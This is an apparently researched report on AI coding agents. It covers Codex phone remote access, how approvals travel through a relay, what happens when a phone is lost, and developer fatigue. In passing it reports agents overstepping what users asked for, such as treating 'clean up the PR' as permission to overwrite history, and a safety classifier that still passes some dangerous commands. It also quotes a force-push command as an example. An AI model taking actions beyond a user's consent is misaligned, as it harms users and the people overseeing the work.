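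Centaur's record also took a lot of human work. Centaur employed one test engineer for every designer, and one or two engineers sorted through the failures. They spent less time reading code and more time deciding what to test, which is probably a good tradeoff for a company with many agents. But one person running three sessions could take longer to write a good random test than to read the change.

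Restricted permissions guard against a different danger, destructive commands. If the woman gives an agent a copy of her database and no access to the original, a command that deletes three tables leaves the original intact, however little attention she pays. Anthropic calls this kind of isolation safe but laborious, because each new ability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

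Auto mode is less trouble but makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. After the August experiment, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A safe command can also install code that is wrong.

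In *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, Lawson (2026) has Claude, Codex and Cursor's Bugbot each review the same pull request and rank the bugs they find. He says that using several different models reduces the number of imaginary bugs they report. In his experience, bugs are now easy to find, but it is hard to decide which are real and which matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing without a rise in the rate of later fixes. But that rate reflects only bugs that somebody has noticed. In Sumner's translation of Bun, at least 19 bugs got past the reviewing agents and more than a million automatic checks.

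## Why did OpenAI offer Codex on the phone, and what does it change?

OpenAI says an agent can work for hours and still need a quick decision from someone who has left the desk. The phone lets that person answer from anywhere. It doesn't run the agent, though, so a laptop hosting a session still has to be awake and online.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), published on 14 May, is mostly about agents having to wait for people. OpenAI wrote that agents were taking on longer jobs, and people needed an easy way to answer a question, approve the next step or change direction. It said a "quick check-in" could keep a session going or avoid work that would later have to be redone.

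In one of the company's examples, a developer asks Codex to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, before she leaves for the office. She expects to review the result at her desk. During her commute, Codex finds two workable approaches and pauses for her to choose. She compares them on her phone and picks one, and the work continues while she travels.

Suppose Codex stops for a decision ten minutes into a developer's 50-minute journey. Without phone access, it would wait 40 minutes for an answer that might take her one. Longer absences mean longer delays, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI brings Codex to mobile devices, adds more customization features* (2026) pointed out that a task could previously be held up for hours.

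The example leaves out where the agent is running. If it is running on the laptop in her bag and the laptop is asleep, Codex can't do any work during the journey. The example works if she left a computer running at home or if the code is on a server.

Semafor went further than OpenAI in suggesting that the feature might solve the laptop problem. OpenAI didn't mention half-open laptops. It came closest when it promised that people could keep long tasks moving "without staying tied to a single machine", at the end of a passage about companies whose developers already work on managed remote computers, which don't sleep when someone shuts a laptop.

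The feature launched as a preview on iPhone and Android for every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. At first, the host machine had to be a Mac.

### How an approval reaches the phone

To connect the two devices, the user opens Codex on the Mac, starts the mobile setup and scans a QR code with the phone. Both devices must be signed in to the same ChatGPT account. The Mac then appears on the phone as a host.

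Suppose the woman with the recipe site has done this and gone to lunch, leaving her laptop open and plugged in. Her agent tries to download a package. The harness on the laptop stops, as it did before, and displays the command. It also sends the request to her phone through a relay, an OpenAI service that passes messages between her devices. She taps to allow the download, her answer returns through the relay, and the harness runs the command on the laptop. The test results then reach her phone the same way.

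With the relay, she doesn't have to open her laptop to connections from the internet, which strangers could use to attack it. Claude Code has an equivalent feature, Remote Control. According to Anthropic's documentation, its program on the user's computer makes only outgoing connections and regularly checks Anthropic's servers for work to do.

According to OpenAI, her files, passwords and permissions stay on the laptop. The phone receives screenshots, terminal output, test results and diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed. Some code from her files therefore leaves the laptop in the diffs, but she doesn't need a copy of the project on the phone.

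By late June the relay had end-to-end encryption, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Remote Reaches GA* (2026). The encryption should stop the relay from reading the messages it carries between phone and host. It doesn't hide the work from OpenAI, because the harness still has to send the conversation to the model.

From the phone she can also start a session, switch models or send further instructions to an agent that is already working. According to OpenAI's developer blog, "Queue" holds her message until the agent has finished its current response, while "Steer" adds it to the work in progress. If she sees the agent rewriting her recipe titles and queues a message telling it to stop, it may finish rewriting them before it gets the message.

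### Does the laptop still have to stay open?

OpenAI's documentation, *Remote connections*, says remote access stops if the Mac sleeps or loses its network connection, or if Codex is closed. OpenAI advises keeping a laptop plugged in and turning on "Keep this Mac awake". Remote access can then continue while the lid is open. With the lid closed, the laptop also needs an external display, as Macs usually do when used closed.

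So OpenAI tells people using a laptop without a second screen to leave it open, but they no longer have to carry it. The father at the ice rink could have left his laptop plugged in on the kitchen table and checked on the agent from the changing room with his phone. A traveller in an airport gains much less if the laptop is her only computer. She still has to bring it and keep it awake and connected, so the phone only saves her from looking at its screen.

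Later documentation states the same requirement. In July OpenAI merged the Codex desktop app into the ChatGPT one, and its guide to the merged app, *Working on your phone*, tells users to keep the computer "awake, online, and signed in". Happier's *Codex from your phone*, which compares OpenAI's feature with Happier's own product, says that Happier's has the same limit: "a sleeping computer runs nothing." Happier has an interest in finding fault with OpenAI's version, so its admission about its own is fairly persuasive.

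Other companies have the same problem. Anthropic's Remote Control requires the computer to stay on, according to its documentation, although Claude Code reconnects by itself when a sleeping laptop wakes. GitHub lets people steer its Copilot agent from a phone and provides a `/keep-alive` command to stop the computer from going to sleep.

### Locked is different from asleep

A week after the announcement, OpenAI let Codex operate a Mac's apps after the screen had locked, which some reports made sound like a solution. Macworld's *OpenAI’s Codex is now smart enough to control your Mac* (2026) presented the feature as an easier alternative to `caffeinate` and adapters that imitate a monitor. Hall went further in *ChatGPT for iOS and Android can now start Codex work on Windows*, describing remote access to a Mac that was "locked and sleeping".

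A locked Mac can be fully awake with its screen off, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* deals only with locking, not sleep. When an agent needs to click through an app, Codex briefly unlocks the Mac, covers every display so that passers-by can't see the desktop, and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or pointer. This helps someone who has left a Mac running in an office, but it can't help an agent whose laptop is asleep.

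Remote control reached Windows in late May, but The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* advised users to leave the computer unlocked if an agent had to operate its apps while they were away. That would have let anyone who walked past use the computer. The agent also took over the pointer and the active window.

### Using a different host

If the host is a Mac or PC that stays on at home, the phone connects to that computer and the laptop can stay shut.

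A developer who runs agents on a rented server may still need to keep her laptop open. On the day of the phone announcement, OpenAI also made sessions on remote computers generally available in the Codex app, which connects to them through SSH, a standard way to log in to one computer from another. But according to *Remote connections*, the phone reaches the server through the Mac running the Codex app. If that Mac is her laptop and she shuts it, the agent may be able to carry on for a while, but she can't answer its next question from her phone.

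| Where the session runs | What the phone connects to | Can she shut the laptop and still answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Her laptop | The laptop | Only with mains power and a display |
| An always-on Mac or PC | That Mac or PC | Yes |
| A server, through her laptop | The laptop | Only with mains power and a display |
| A server, through an always-on Mac or PC | That Mac or PC | Yes |
| OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's cloud | Yes |

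The last row describes a separate service. According to Happier's summary of the August documentation, a user can't move a running session from her own computer to Codex's cloud, so she has to decide before she starts whether she will want to shut the laptop.

Renting a server became easier. Tech Dev Notes' *Official release notes (2026-06-25)* (2026) records that in June OpenAI introduced a plugin that lets Codex set up a machine at the hosting company DigitalOcean and connect to it. Railway, another hosting company, has instructions for using its machines, but they also start in the Codex app on the user's own computer.

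The phone may be able to work without that computer. *How to enable Codex remote control with only the Codex CLI* (2026), a programmer's guide from August, describes a method that doesn't use the desktop app. The user starts a background program from the command line, gets a pairing code from it, and types the code into the phone. If this works on an ordinary Linux server, the phone could connect straight to a machine that never sleeps. However, the guide's test was on Windows 11, and the method uses an experimental interface that OpenAI could change.

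### From preview to ordinary feature

On 25 June, six weeks after the preview began, OpenAI made remote control, which it calls Remote, generally available on all ChatGPT plans for Mac and Windows hosts. Each phone now paired with a particular computer.

In July OpenAI also released Codex Micro, a keypad for controlling agents. It gives developers another way to send instructions but doesn't move the work to a different computer.

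According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a November change made the app resume interrupted local sessions when the user reopens it after a quit or crash, provided the sessions were active in the previous 24 hours. An October update had let the user choose whether to resume them or leave them paused. Someone still has to reopen the app, so the November change helps a developer returning to her desk more than one who is out.

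### An hour away

To estimate how much the phone can help when the laptop is awake, suppose the woman leaves the laptop open and plugged in and goes out for an hour. Each of her sessions can work for 20 minutes before it needs an answer.

Without a phone, no session can work for more than 20 of the 60 minutes. A session that was already halfway to its next question when she left works for only ten. Opening more sessions increases the total work done, but each still stops at its first question.

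Now suppose she has a phone, takes one minute to answer each question, and has staggered the sessions so that no two stop together. Each session then has a 21-minute cycle, with 20 minutes of work and one of waiting for her. Twelve sessions ask

12 × 60 / 21 ≈ 34 questions an hour.

| Sessions | Total work without a phone, at most | Total work with a phone | Questions in the hour | Time between questions |
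|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 57 minutes | 3 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 2 hours 51 minutes | 9 | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 4 hours | 11 hours 26 minutes | 34 | 1 minute 45 seconds |

The phone nearly triples the work in every row. She spends about three minutes of the hour answering questions with one session and 34 minutes with twelve, which leaves her 45 seconds between answers. She could do that on a train, but it would keep interrupting her lunch.

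One minute per answer is also optimistic, because typing on a phone and scrolling through an agent's explanation could easily take three. At three minutes each, the figure used earlier to calculate how many agents she could supervise, just 20 answers across the twelve sessions would fill the hour.

She can get much of the benefit with far fewer interruptions. If three sessions each begin a 20-minute stretch of work as she leaves, all three have stopped by the time she looks at the phone half an hour later. She spends three minutes answering them, and each works for another 20 minutes, which doubles their combined work from one hour to two. Answering every question as it arrives would add less than another hour of work, and she would have to take out the phone about nine times.

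### User demand

OpenAI presented the feature as something people wanted. Its post on the day, reproduced in MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026), began, "You've been asking for this one". At least some users had. *Turn ChatGPT into a Remote AI Operator* (2026), posted on OpenAI's developer forum on 9 April, proposed controlling the Codex desktop app from a phone. Semafor's writer had also asked OpenAI about such a feature.

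Teodosin explained the appeal in the Hacker News discussion *Codex is now in the ChatGPT mobile app*. Teodosin had used Claude Code when away from home and unable to stop thinking about a project, producing drafts to polish later. Teodosin then switched to Codex because of complaints about Claude's performance, and missed being able to do this.

That comment is evidence of demand, and it also shows why OpenAI might have worried about a competitor.

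### Competition with Anthropic

SiliconANGLE reported that Claude Code arrived on phones about eight months before Codex. Anthropic's app now gives access to both cloud sessions and Remote Control, which was already in preview on all plans by May, according to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic, so rivalry as a motive is an inference, though an easy one. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Codex coding app to mobile* described the release as more than a response to Anthropic and connected it with OpenAI's plan for a "super app" combining its products. The July merger of the Codex and ChatGPT desktop apps fits that interpretation.

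OpenAI and Anthropic were watching each other by the summer. 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, reports that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing that Codex and its new companion, ChatGPT Work, had reached seven million users. Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, according to a tracking firm cited in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Anthropic still had more revenue overall.

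### More use of a paid product

A phone also makes people use Codex more. In the example with twelve sessions, the agents do up to four hours of work without the phone and more than eleven with it. Some of the extra work would have happened after lunch anyway, but a user who finishes her jobs sooner can start others. If she reaches the limit of her subscription, she may pay for a larger plan.

OpenAI didn't say it put Codex on the phone to increase use. In the short run, extra use could cost it money, because people on fixed subscriptions don't pay for each additional command. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) noted that computing power was AI companies' most precious resource and that OpenAI had been subsidising it to increase use. The day before the phone launch, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had announced an offer for companies that switched to Codex.

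OpenAI kept giving away capacity in July. According to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), the company reset users' allowances as it passed user milestones and temporarily removed the five-hour limit from several paid plans. It did this while its systems were struggling to handle the traffic. OpenAI seems to want people to form a habit of using Codex first and to deal with the cost later.

SiliconANGLE described an opposite effect: a developer who can interrupt an agent from her phone wastes fewer tokens on work that has gone wrong. That is plausible for a single job. But for the twelve-session hour to use no more tokens than before, her interruptions would have to save about 65% of the tokens, and most of the questions she gets would be requests to continue.

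User need is the only motive OpenAI stated, and the forum post and Hacker News comment support it. It is compatible with the other two possible motives, matching a feature a competitor already has and getting people to use the product more. Together, the three would give OpenAI a strong reason to build the feature.

### Did the phone bring in more users?

More than four million people were using Codex every week when the feature launched. The figure had been three million just over a month earlier, according to TechRadar's *'A new rhythm for collaboration is emerging'*. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that it had passed five million by 2 June and that people outside software development made up about a fifth of the total.

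That extra million took less than three weeks, so phone access may have attracted some people. But OpenAI made several other changes in those weeks, and the next million took almost six weeks. The total then jumped from six million to eight million within days after 9 July, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model, merged the desktop apps and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.

By October, more than 40 million people a week were using Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). That is about ten times the May figure, but the two aren't usefully comparable because the May figure covered Codex alone. In July, 字母榜 complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of the new users were existing ChatGPT customers trying an added feature. Neither the May nor the October figure shows how many people control an agent from a phone.

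### Checking code on a small screen

Axios warned on the day of the launch that people might make more mistakes when approving agents' actions on a small screen while doing something else. This is likely, though the size of the effect is unknown. Even Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and someone using a phone on a train has at least as many reasons to approve a command hastily.

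The risk depends on what the agent is asking. A choice between two approaches can fit on a phone perfectly well if the agent explains it clearly. So can a picture of the recipe site's new print layout. A long command is harder. Suppose an agent asks to run this:

`npm test && git push --force origin main`

The first half runs the site's tests. If they pass, the second half uploads the agent's version and overwrites the main one, including any changes others have made in the meantime. If the woman sees only the first few words in a notification, she might think she is approving a test.

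Long diffs are worse. On a wide monitor she can put the old and new code side by side and look up a function in another file. On a phone, lines that fit on the monitor wrap onto two or three, and she has to remember what the other file contained. She also can't easily try the program if it is running only on the laptop. She can ask the agent for screenshots, but then she is relying on evidence the agent chose, as Dan Luu was with the misleading video of a bug.

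Some users in the Hacker News thread sensibly start a draft from the phone and leave careful review, testing and debugging until they are back at the desk. This saves waiting time without encouraging hasty approval, but it leaves a lot of work to review later. After an hour with twelve sessions, the woman would return to more than eleven hours of agents' work that she had answered questions about but not properly read.

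OpenAI's advice in *Computer Use* rules out some tasks when the user is away from the computer. It tells users to stay present when an agent handles accounts, payments, passwords or security settings, and to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they are present and can approve each step. A user with a phone can approve each step but isn't present at the computer to take over if the agent opens the wrong window.

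Readers of MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) worried more about trusting OpenAI than about their own attention. The most popular comment asked what could possibly go wrong if an AI company had "total screen recording and control" of a locked laptop. Codex needs permission to record the screen, but it also has to ask before using each new app. The commenter's worry is more justified for people who choose "Always allow", because Codex then stops asking.

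### If someone loses the phone

Someone who steals a paired phone and can open the ChatGPT app on it can start a session on the owner's computer and ask for private files. The host's limits still apply, but many of them only require the agent to ask for approval, which the thief can give. At launch, OpenAI warned users to pair only devices they own and trust.

Someone who knows only the woman's password should have a harder time, because pairing requires a code from her computer. Her ordinary phone lock is therefore an important protection, as is any extra sign-in step.

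If the phone is lost or stolen, she can end its session from another device. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a page for logging out one device or all of them. Logging out everywhere may take up to 30 minutes, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The page doesn't show sessions from the command-line version of Codex, and it isn't available for accounts linked to an employer's sign-in system.

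OpenAI also offers a stricter option, Advanced Account Security, which requires people to sign in more often and makes recovery slower. An owner who has lost her other ways to sign in can use a recovery key, but she has to wait 48 hours before the account unlocks. The delay protects her from a thief who has found the key, though it would also keep her from responding to any agents waiting for her.

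Anthropic has a more specific protection called Trusted Devices. It requires a person to register each phone or browser before using it for Remote Control, and to have signed in within the past 18 hours. After 18 hours, a face scan, fingerprint or passkey renews access, so a thief with an unlocked phone would need the owner's face or another way to sign in. The feature is in beta and off by default. When an organisation turns it on, sessions already running remain unprotected until they end.

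While connected, Remote Control also stores the full conversation on Anthropic's servers, including what the agent did on the computer, so that a phone can catch up after losing its signal. Some of what the agent has read therefore leaves the laptop, even if the files stay there.

If the woman still has the laptop, she can stop remote access without waiting for any company's servers. She can remove the phone in the app's connection settings or choose Sleep, which works immediately. She can't do that to an always-on Mac at home unless she can reach it some other way or someone there can switch it off.

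## What does being always reachable by agents do to work and rest?

Developers say agents let them leave the desk while work continues, but also make it easy to keep working all evening. At one software company, evening and weekend work rose somewhat after people started using AI. In surveys, many developers say supervising agents is tiring, though most of them also say agents have reduced their workload.

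### Thirty seconds at a time

In *The Four-Hour Session Treadmill* (16 March 2026), a newsletter writer at the University of Virginia describes how using Claude Code took over evenings that had been free of work. The writer would spend about 30 seconds typing a prompt, do something else for 20 minutes, then come back to read the result and send another. A response could take half an hour. "Typing a few prompts and walking away doesn't feel like working," the writer explains.

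At about one prompt every half hour, a developer sends about eight prompts between seven and eleven in the evening, which takes four minutes of typing in total. Reading the results takes longer. The writer's attention kept drifting back to the open laptop between prompts, even though it is easy to think of such an evening as time off.

Seeing each result also gives people ideas for what to ask for next. When an agent finishes work on the recipe site's search, the woman may notice that the ingredient list has the same fault, and she can ask for a fix in one sentence. The Virginia writer had another incentive because Anthropic was running a two-week promotion that doubled the usage allowance outside peak hours.

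This is one person's account, but others have described the same habit. Willison (2026) wrote in February that he had talked to people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist "just one more prompt."

The best-known account is by Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer who published the essay "The AI Vampire" that month. He compared prompting to pulling the lever of a slot machine, with random rewards and an occasional big payout (LeadDev, *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep*, 2026). He also described falling asleep suddenly after long sessions and said his colleagues were considering nap pods for the office (Nolan, *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, 2026).

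Yegge's account is also testimony, and his working day is unusual. He created Gas Town, a program that coordinates many coding agents. *The AI Vampire with Gas Town's Steve Yegge* (2026), a Hanselminutes podcast interview, covers what it is like to manage ten or twenty Claude Code sessions at once, while most users run one or two.

The slot machine comparison is only partly convincing. An agent's results are unpredictable, but a developer can improve her chances by writing a clearer request, and when the code works she has something useful. Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, gave LeadDev a simpler explanation. A promising idea had always kept him up late, and with agents he felt he had one every day. Side projects take up his weekends. That could be compulsion, or the effect of an absorbing hobby becoming much faster.

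### A company where the work expanded

The claim that AI intensifies work comes largely from a study of one American technology company with about 200 employees. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, published its early findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Their fieldwork ran from April to December 2025 and included observation two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that she also attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

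Employees took on work that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. Some of this gave engineers more work, because they had to coach colleagues who had started programming with AI and review their code. People also kept more tasks open at once, running agents in the background while they sat in meetings or reviewed code. They sent prompts at lunch, in the evening and just before leaving their desks. The company hadn't required any of this. Some employees found that their breaks had become less refreshing, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*.

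Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum and new abilities while they were prompting, but later described being busier and less able to disconnect. If the enjoyment comes with each prompt and the tiredness comes later, that would help explain why people keep going.

The study is good evidence of how work spreads, because Ye watched it happen, but weaker evidence of how much AI was responsible. It had no similar company without AI for comparison, and its findings are preliminary. The interviews also included designers, product staff and operations staff, so coding agents were only part of what Ye and Ranganathan studied.

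Ye thinks the extra output can become the new standard, which pushes people to do still more. Software professionals in other studies describe this pressure. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), who had been given more work and less time to do it, said, "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described self-imposed pressure: "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more".

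Srinivasa Desikan (2026) points out in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that even Willison, who chooses his own hours and projects, is worn out by about 11 in the morning after running four agents in parallel. Srinivasa Desikan contrasts him with a junior engineer in San Francisco who felt he had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions. Willison can at least stop at 11, while an employee in that position has much less say over when the day ends.

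### How tiring is it to supervise agents?

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about "AI brain fry", their term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people with several tools or agents were most at risk. The figure was 18% among software developers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

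The survey question was whether people had ever felt this way, so the 14% includes anyone who felt it only once. According to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, workers who did a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These gaps are modest, and a survey taken at one time can't show what caused them. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and get more tired. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) adds that people with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue, but the two terms are mostly different ways of saying that one's mind is tired.

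*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September. Of these, 83% reported that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% that agents had reduced their mental effort. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and supervision that demanding.

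The two answers are compatible, because an agent can save the woman four hours of routine programming and leave her with one hour of difficult reading. The tasks the developers most often found demanding were understanding code they hadn't written (59%) and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%). Those who struggled more to monitor agents while doing something else were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a moderate correlation of 0.34). The developers volunteered and could receive $6, so the sample was not representative.

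*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey at JetBrains. Among technical staff who used agents, 51% said agents had lowered their cognitive load (the mental processing their work required) and 31% said agents had raised it. These answers barely correlated with how many hours people thought they had saved (0.11). One employee wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its staff may like them more than most developers do.

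On this evidence, agents leave a large minority of developers more tired and give relief to a larger number. It is harder to say whether extra sessions cause the tiredness. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) notes that few studies have examined professional developers' cognitive load during real work with AI. A useful experiment would randomly assign developers to run two or six sessions at once for several weeks, then compare their fatigue and mistakes.

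### Evenings and weekends

The best figures on working hours come from the software company that set out to double its merged pull requests. He et al. looked at when developers opened pull requests, saved code and wrote reviews. They counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from the developer's usual weekday time in 2024. The last column of the table shows the estimated change when a developer began using AI, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month.

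| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Estimated change on starting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-hours share of activity | 7% | 11% | 2 percentage points more |
| Weekend days with activity, per month | 0.29 | 0.59 | 31% more |
| Time from first to last activity in a day | 4.7 hours | 5.6 hours | 20 minutes more |

The average developer went from working one weekend day every three and a half months to one about every seven weeks. That is a real change, but far smaller than the lost weekends Sims described. These figures may overstate the extra hours, because someone who produces more pull requests leaves more timestamps even without working longer. They could also miss much of what the Virginia writer was doing, because 30 seconds of prompting on a Saturday leaves no timestamp unless it leads to saved code or a pull request.

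Multitudes, a company that measures software teams, reported a bigger effect among more than 500 developers. Commits outside their normal hours rose by 19.6%, according to Scientific American, while merged pull requests rose by 27.2%. If all commits grew as fast as merged pull requests, the share made outside normal hours fell by about 6%. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, said interviews suggested that developers felt more pressure to get work done, so employers' expectations may explain part of the increase.

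*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits involving AI in public code came outside working hours, slightly more than the 35.8% of other commits. It found no consistent difference at weekends.

LeadDev's much more dramatic claim, that AI had driven a 46% rise in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58% rise on Sundays, is not well supported. The numbers come from ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), which covers 163,638 employees whose computer activity the company's software records. Saturday work rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes between 2023 and 2025, presumably among people who worked that day. But ActivTrak didn't separate AI users from everyone else in these weekend figures, so they can't show that AI caused the increase. Over the same years, the average workday became nine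 minutes shorter, and the share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%.

Studies of the wider workforce disagree. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found longer hours and less leisure in jobs more exposed to AI. People who moved into a highly exposed job worked 3.5 hours more a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025). Exposure is a measure of the job, though, so these workers may not have used AI themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed Korean workers and found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers spent most of the saved time on leisure while at work.

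None of these studies assigned AI at random. He and colleagues come closest to showing causation, because they followed the same developers before and after adoption. But the developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have started at the beginning of a busy project.

### Working without colleagues

Agents can also reduce the time people spend with one another. In June, Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said on a podcast that working with agents "could start being a lonely experience". Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that Fung's team responded with hackathons and pair-programming lunches. Fung considered both successful and said she learned something whenever she watched a colleague work, but she gave no measure of whether people felt less lonely. Her admission is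 still fairly persuasive, since Anthropic has little to gain from calling its own product isolating.

Kasra Kyanzadeh, an engineer at OpenAI, joined the Codex team in June and quit two months later to make films, according to The News International's *OpenAI engineer quite coding for filmmaking* (2026), which retells a Business Insider interview. He said engineers used to work out a program's structure together, but one person with a handful of agents could now build a whole feature alone. Each agent job took a few minutes, too short for him to become absorbed in anything. He either kept five or six going at once or looked at Twitter while he waited. Reviewing code, which he said nobody had ever liked, filled more and more of his day.

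Kyanzadeh's complaint is much more about having no one to discuss the design with than about being reachable. A phone would have let him answer the agents from somewhere else, but it wouldn't have solved that problem. He is also only one case, and many programmers have always preferred to work alone. Manuel Hoffmann, who studies open-source developers, told Scientific American that people now have less need to interact because they can do more themselves, and that this is "not necessarily a bad thing".

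### Leaving the desk sooner

Some people use agents to get away from the screen. Alon Sabi, a programmer who founded a small company, told LeadDev that he now spends more time deciding what to build than typing, so he goes for walks and plans his next steps. He thinks his experience as an engineering manager helps because he is used to dividing up work and delegating it. He has also been going to bed later because he is excited about his projects, including a game for his family.

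The agent may have let the father at the ice rink attend his daughters' practice when he would otherwise have been at his desk, but he was also glancing at a laptop while he untied their skates.

Nolan reports that Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said the company's engineers could use their phones to have Claude Code fix a bug during their commute, then merge the finished work before reaching the office. This makes the working day longer unless engineers count the commute as work and go home earlier. Söderström was describing how quickly Spotify produced new features, and didn't say when engineers went home.

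### What happened with email

Mobile email brought a similar mixture of freedom and pressure. In *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates interviewed 48 professionals who used it. Individually, they gained flexibility and felt more in control of their work. But as more of them answered from anywhere, colleagues and clients came to expect this, and everyone found it harder to disconnect.

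An agent's question should be easier to ignore than an email. If the woman leaves the question until morning, she loses a night of agent work, but no client is waiting for a reply. She also controls how many questions she gets, since agents only ask about jobs she gives them. The Virginia writer's evenings filled with prompts that nobody else had requested.

Developers who work in a team again face pressure from other people. A developer who runs agents all evening may have four pull requests ready for her colleagues by breakfast, and a manager may begin to expect four from everyone. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

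AI can also reduce the time people spend on messages. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, which gave a randomly chosen half access to Microsoft's Copilot in their email and office programs. Those who used it regularly spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 31%. Because access was random, the reduction can be attributed to Copilot. However, the experiment took place in 2023 and 2024, when Copilot mostly summarised and drafted text and didn't leave people with several long-running jobs to look after.

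### What might help

Checking at fixed times is the remedy with the best evidence, though the evidence comes from studies of email and phone notifications. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), Kushlev and Dunn had 124 adults limit themselves to checking email three times a day for one week and check as often as they liked for another. Participants reported less stress in the limited week. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules. Those who received notifications in three daily batches were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. Those who received none were more anxious.

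For developers running agents, this suggests muting the phone and checking it at a few chosen times, rather than trying to forget the agents. Developers may lose little work this way. With three sessions and an hour away, one check halfway through doubles what the agents would get done with no check.

Developers can also set up runs that rarely need an answer. Wu and colleagues asked when agents should stop and check in, and 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, while 57% chose ambiguous instructions. The woman could clarify her instructions before she starts, have the agent work on a copy of the site, where mistakes do no harm, and save the few remaining decisions for when she is back at her desk.

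That reduces interruptions but doesn't remove the temptation to start another job. The Virginia writer had already switched off Claude Code's permission requests, relying on saved versions of the project to undo any damage, and still spent the evenings prompting. A person with this problem needs a limit on new jobs. For example, she could start one long job before dinner and not read the result until morning.

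Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*. He bases this limit on his own experience, and it may be too high for some people. Willison felt mentally depleted after an hour or two of running parallel projects. Running fewer sessions at once might also help. In the BCG survey, self-rated productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell beyond that, although this isn't a direct measure of the effect of more sessions, since a developer can run ten in one tool.

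Ye and Ranganathan want employers to set the rhythm of work by having teams handle non-urgent AI output in batches, protecting periods of uninterrupted work, and setting aside time for people to talk. They based these proposals on their fieldwork and have not reported testing them. A large company could test the first fairly easily by having half its teams hold agents' non-urgent messages until fixed times, then comparing evening work, errors and fatigue with the other half.

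An employer would also have to keep its targets the same during the test. A developer can mute her phone, but that won't help much if her manager sees how quickly the agents finish and gives her more to do.
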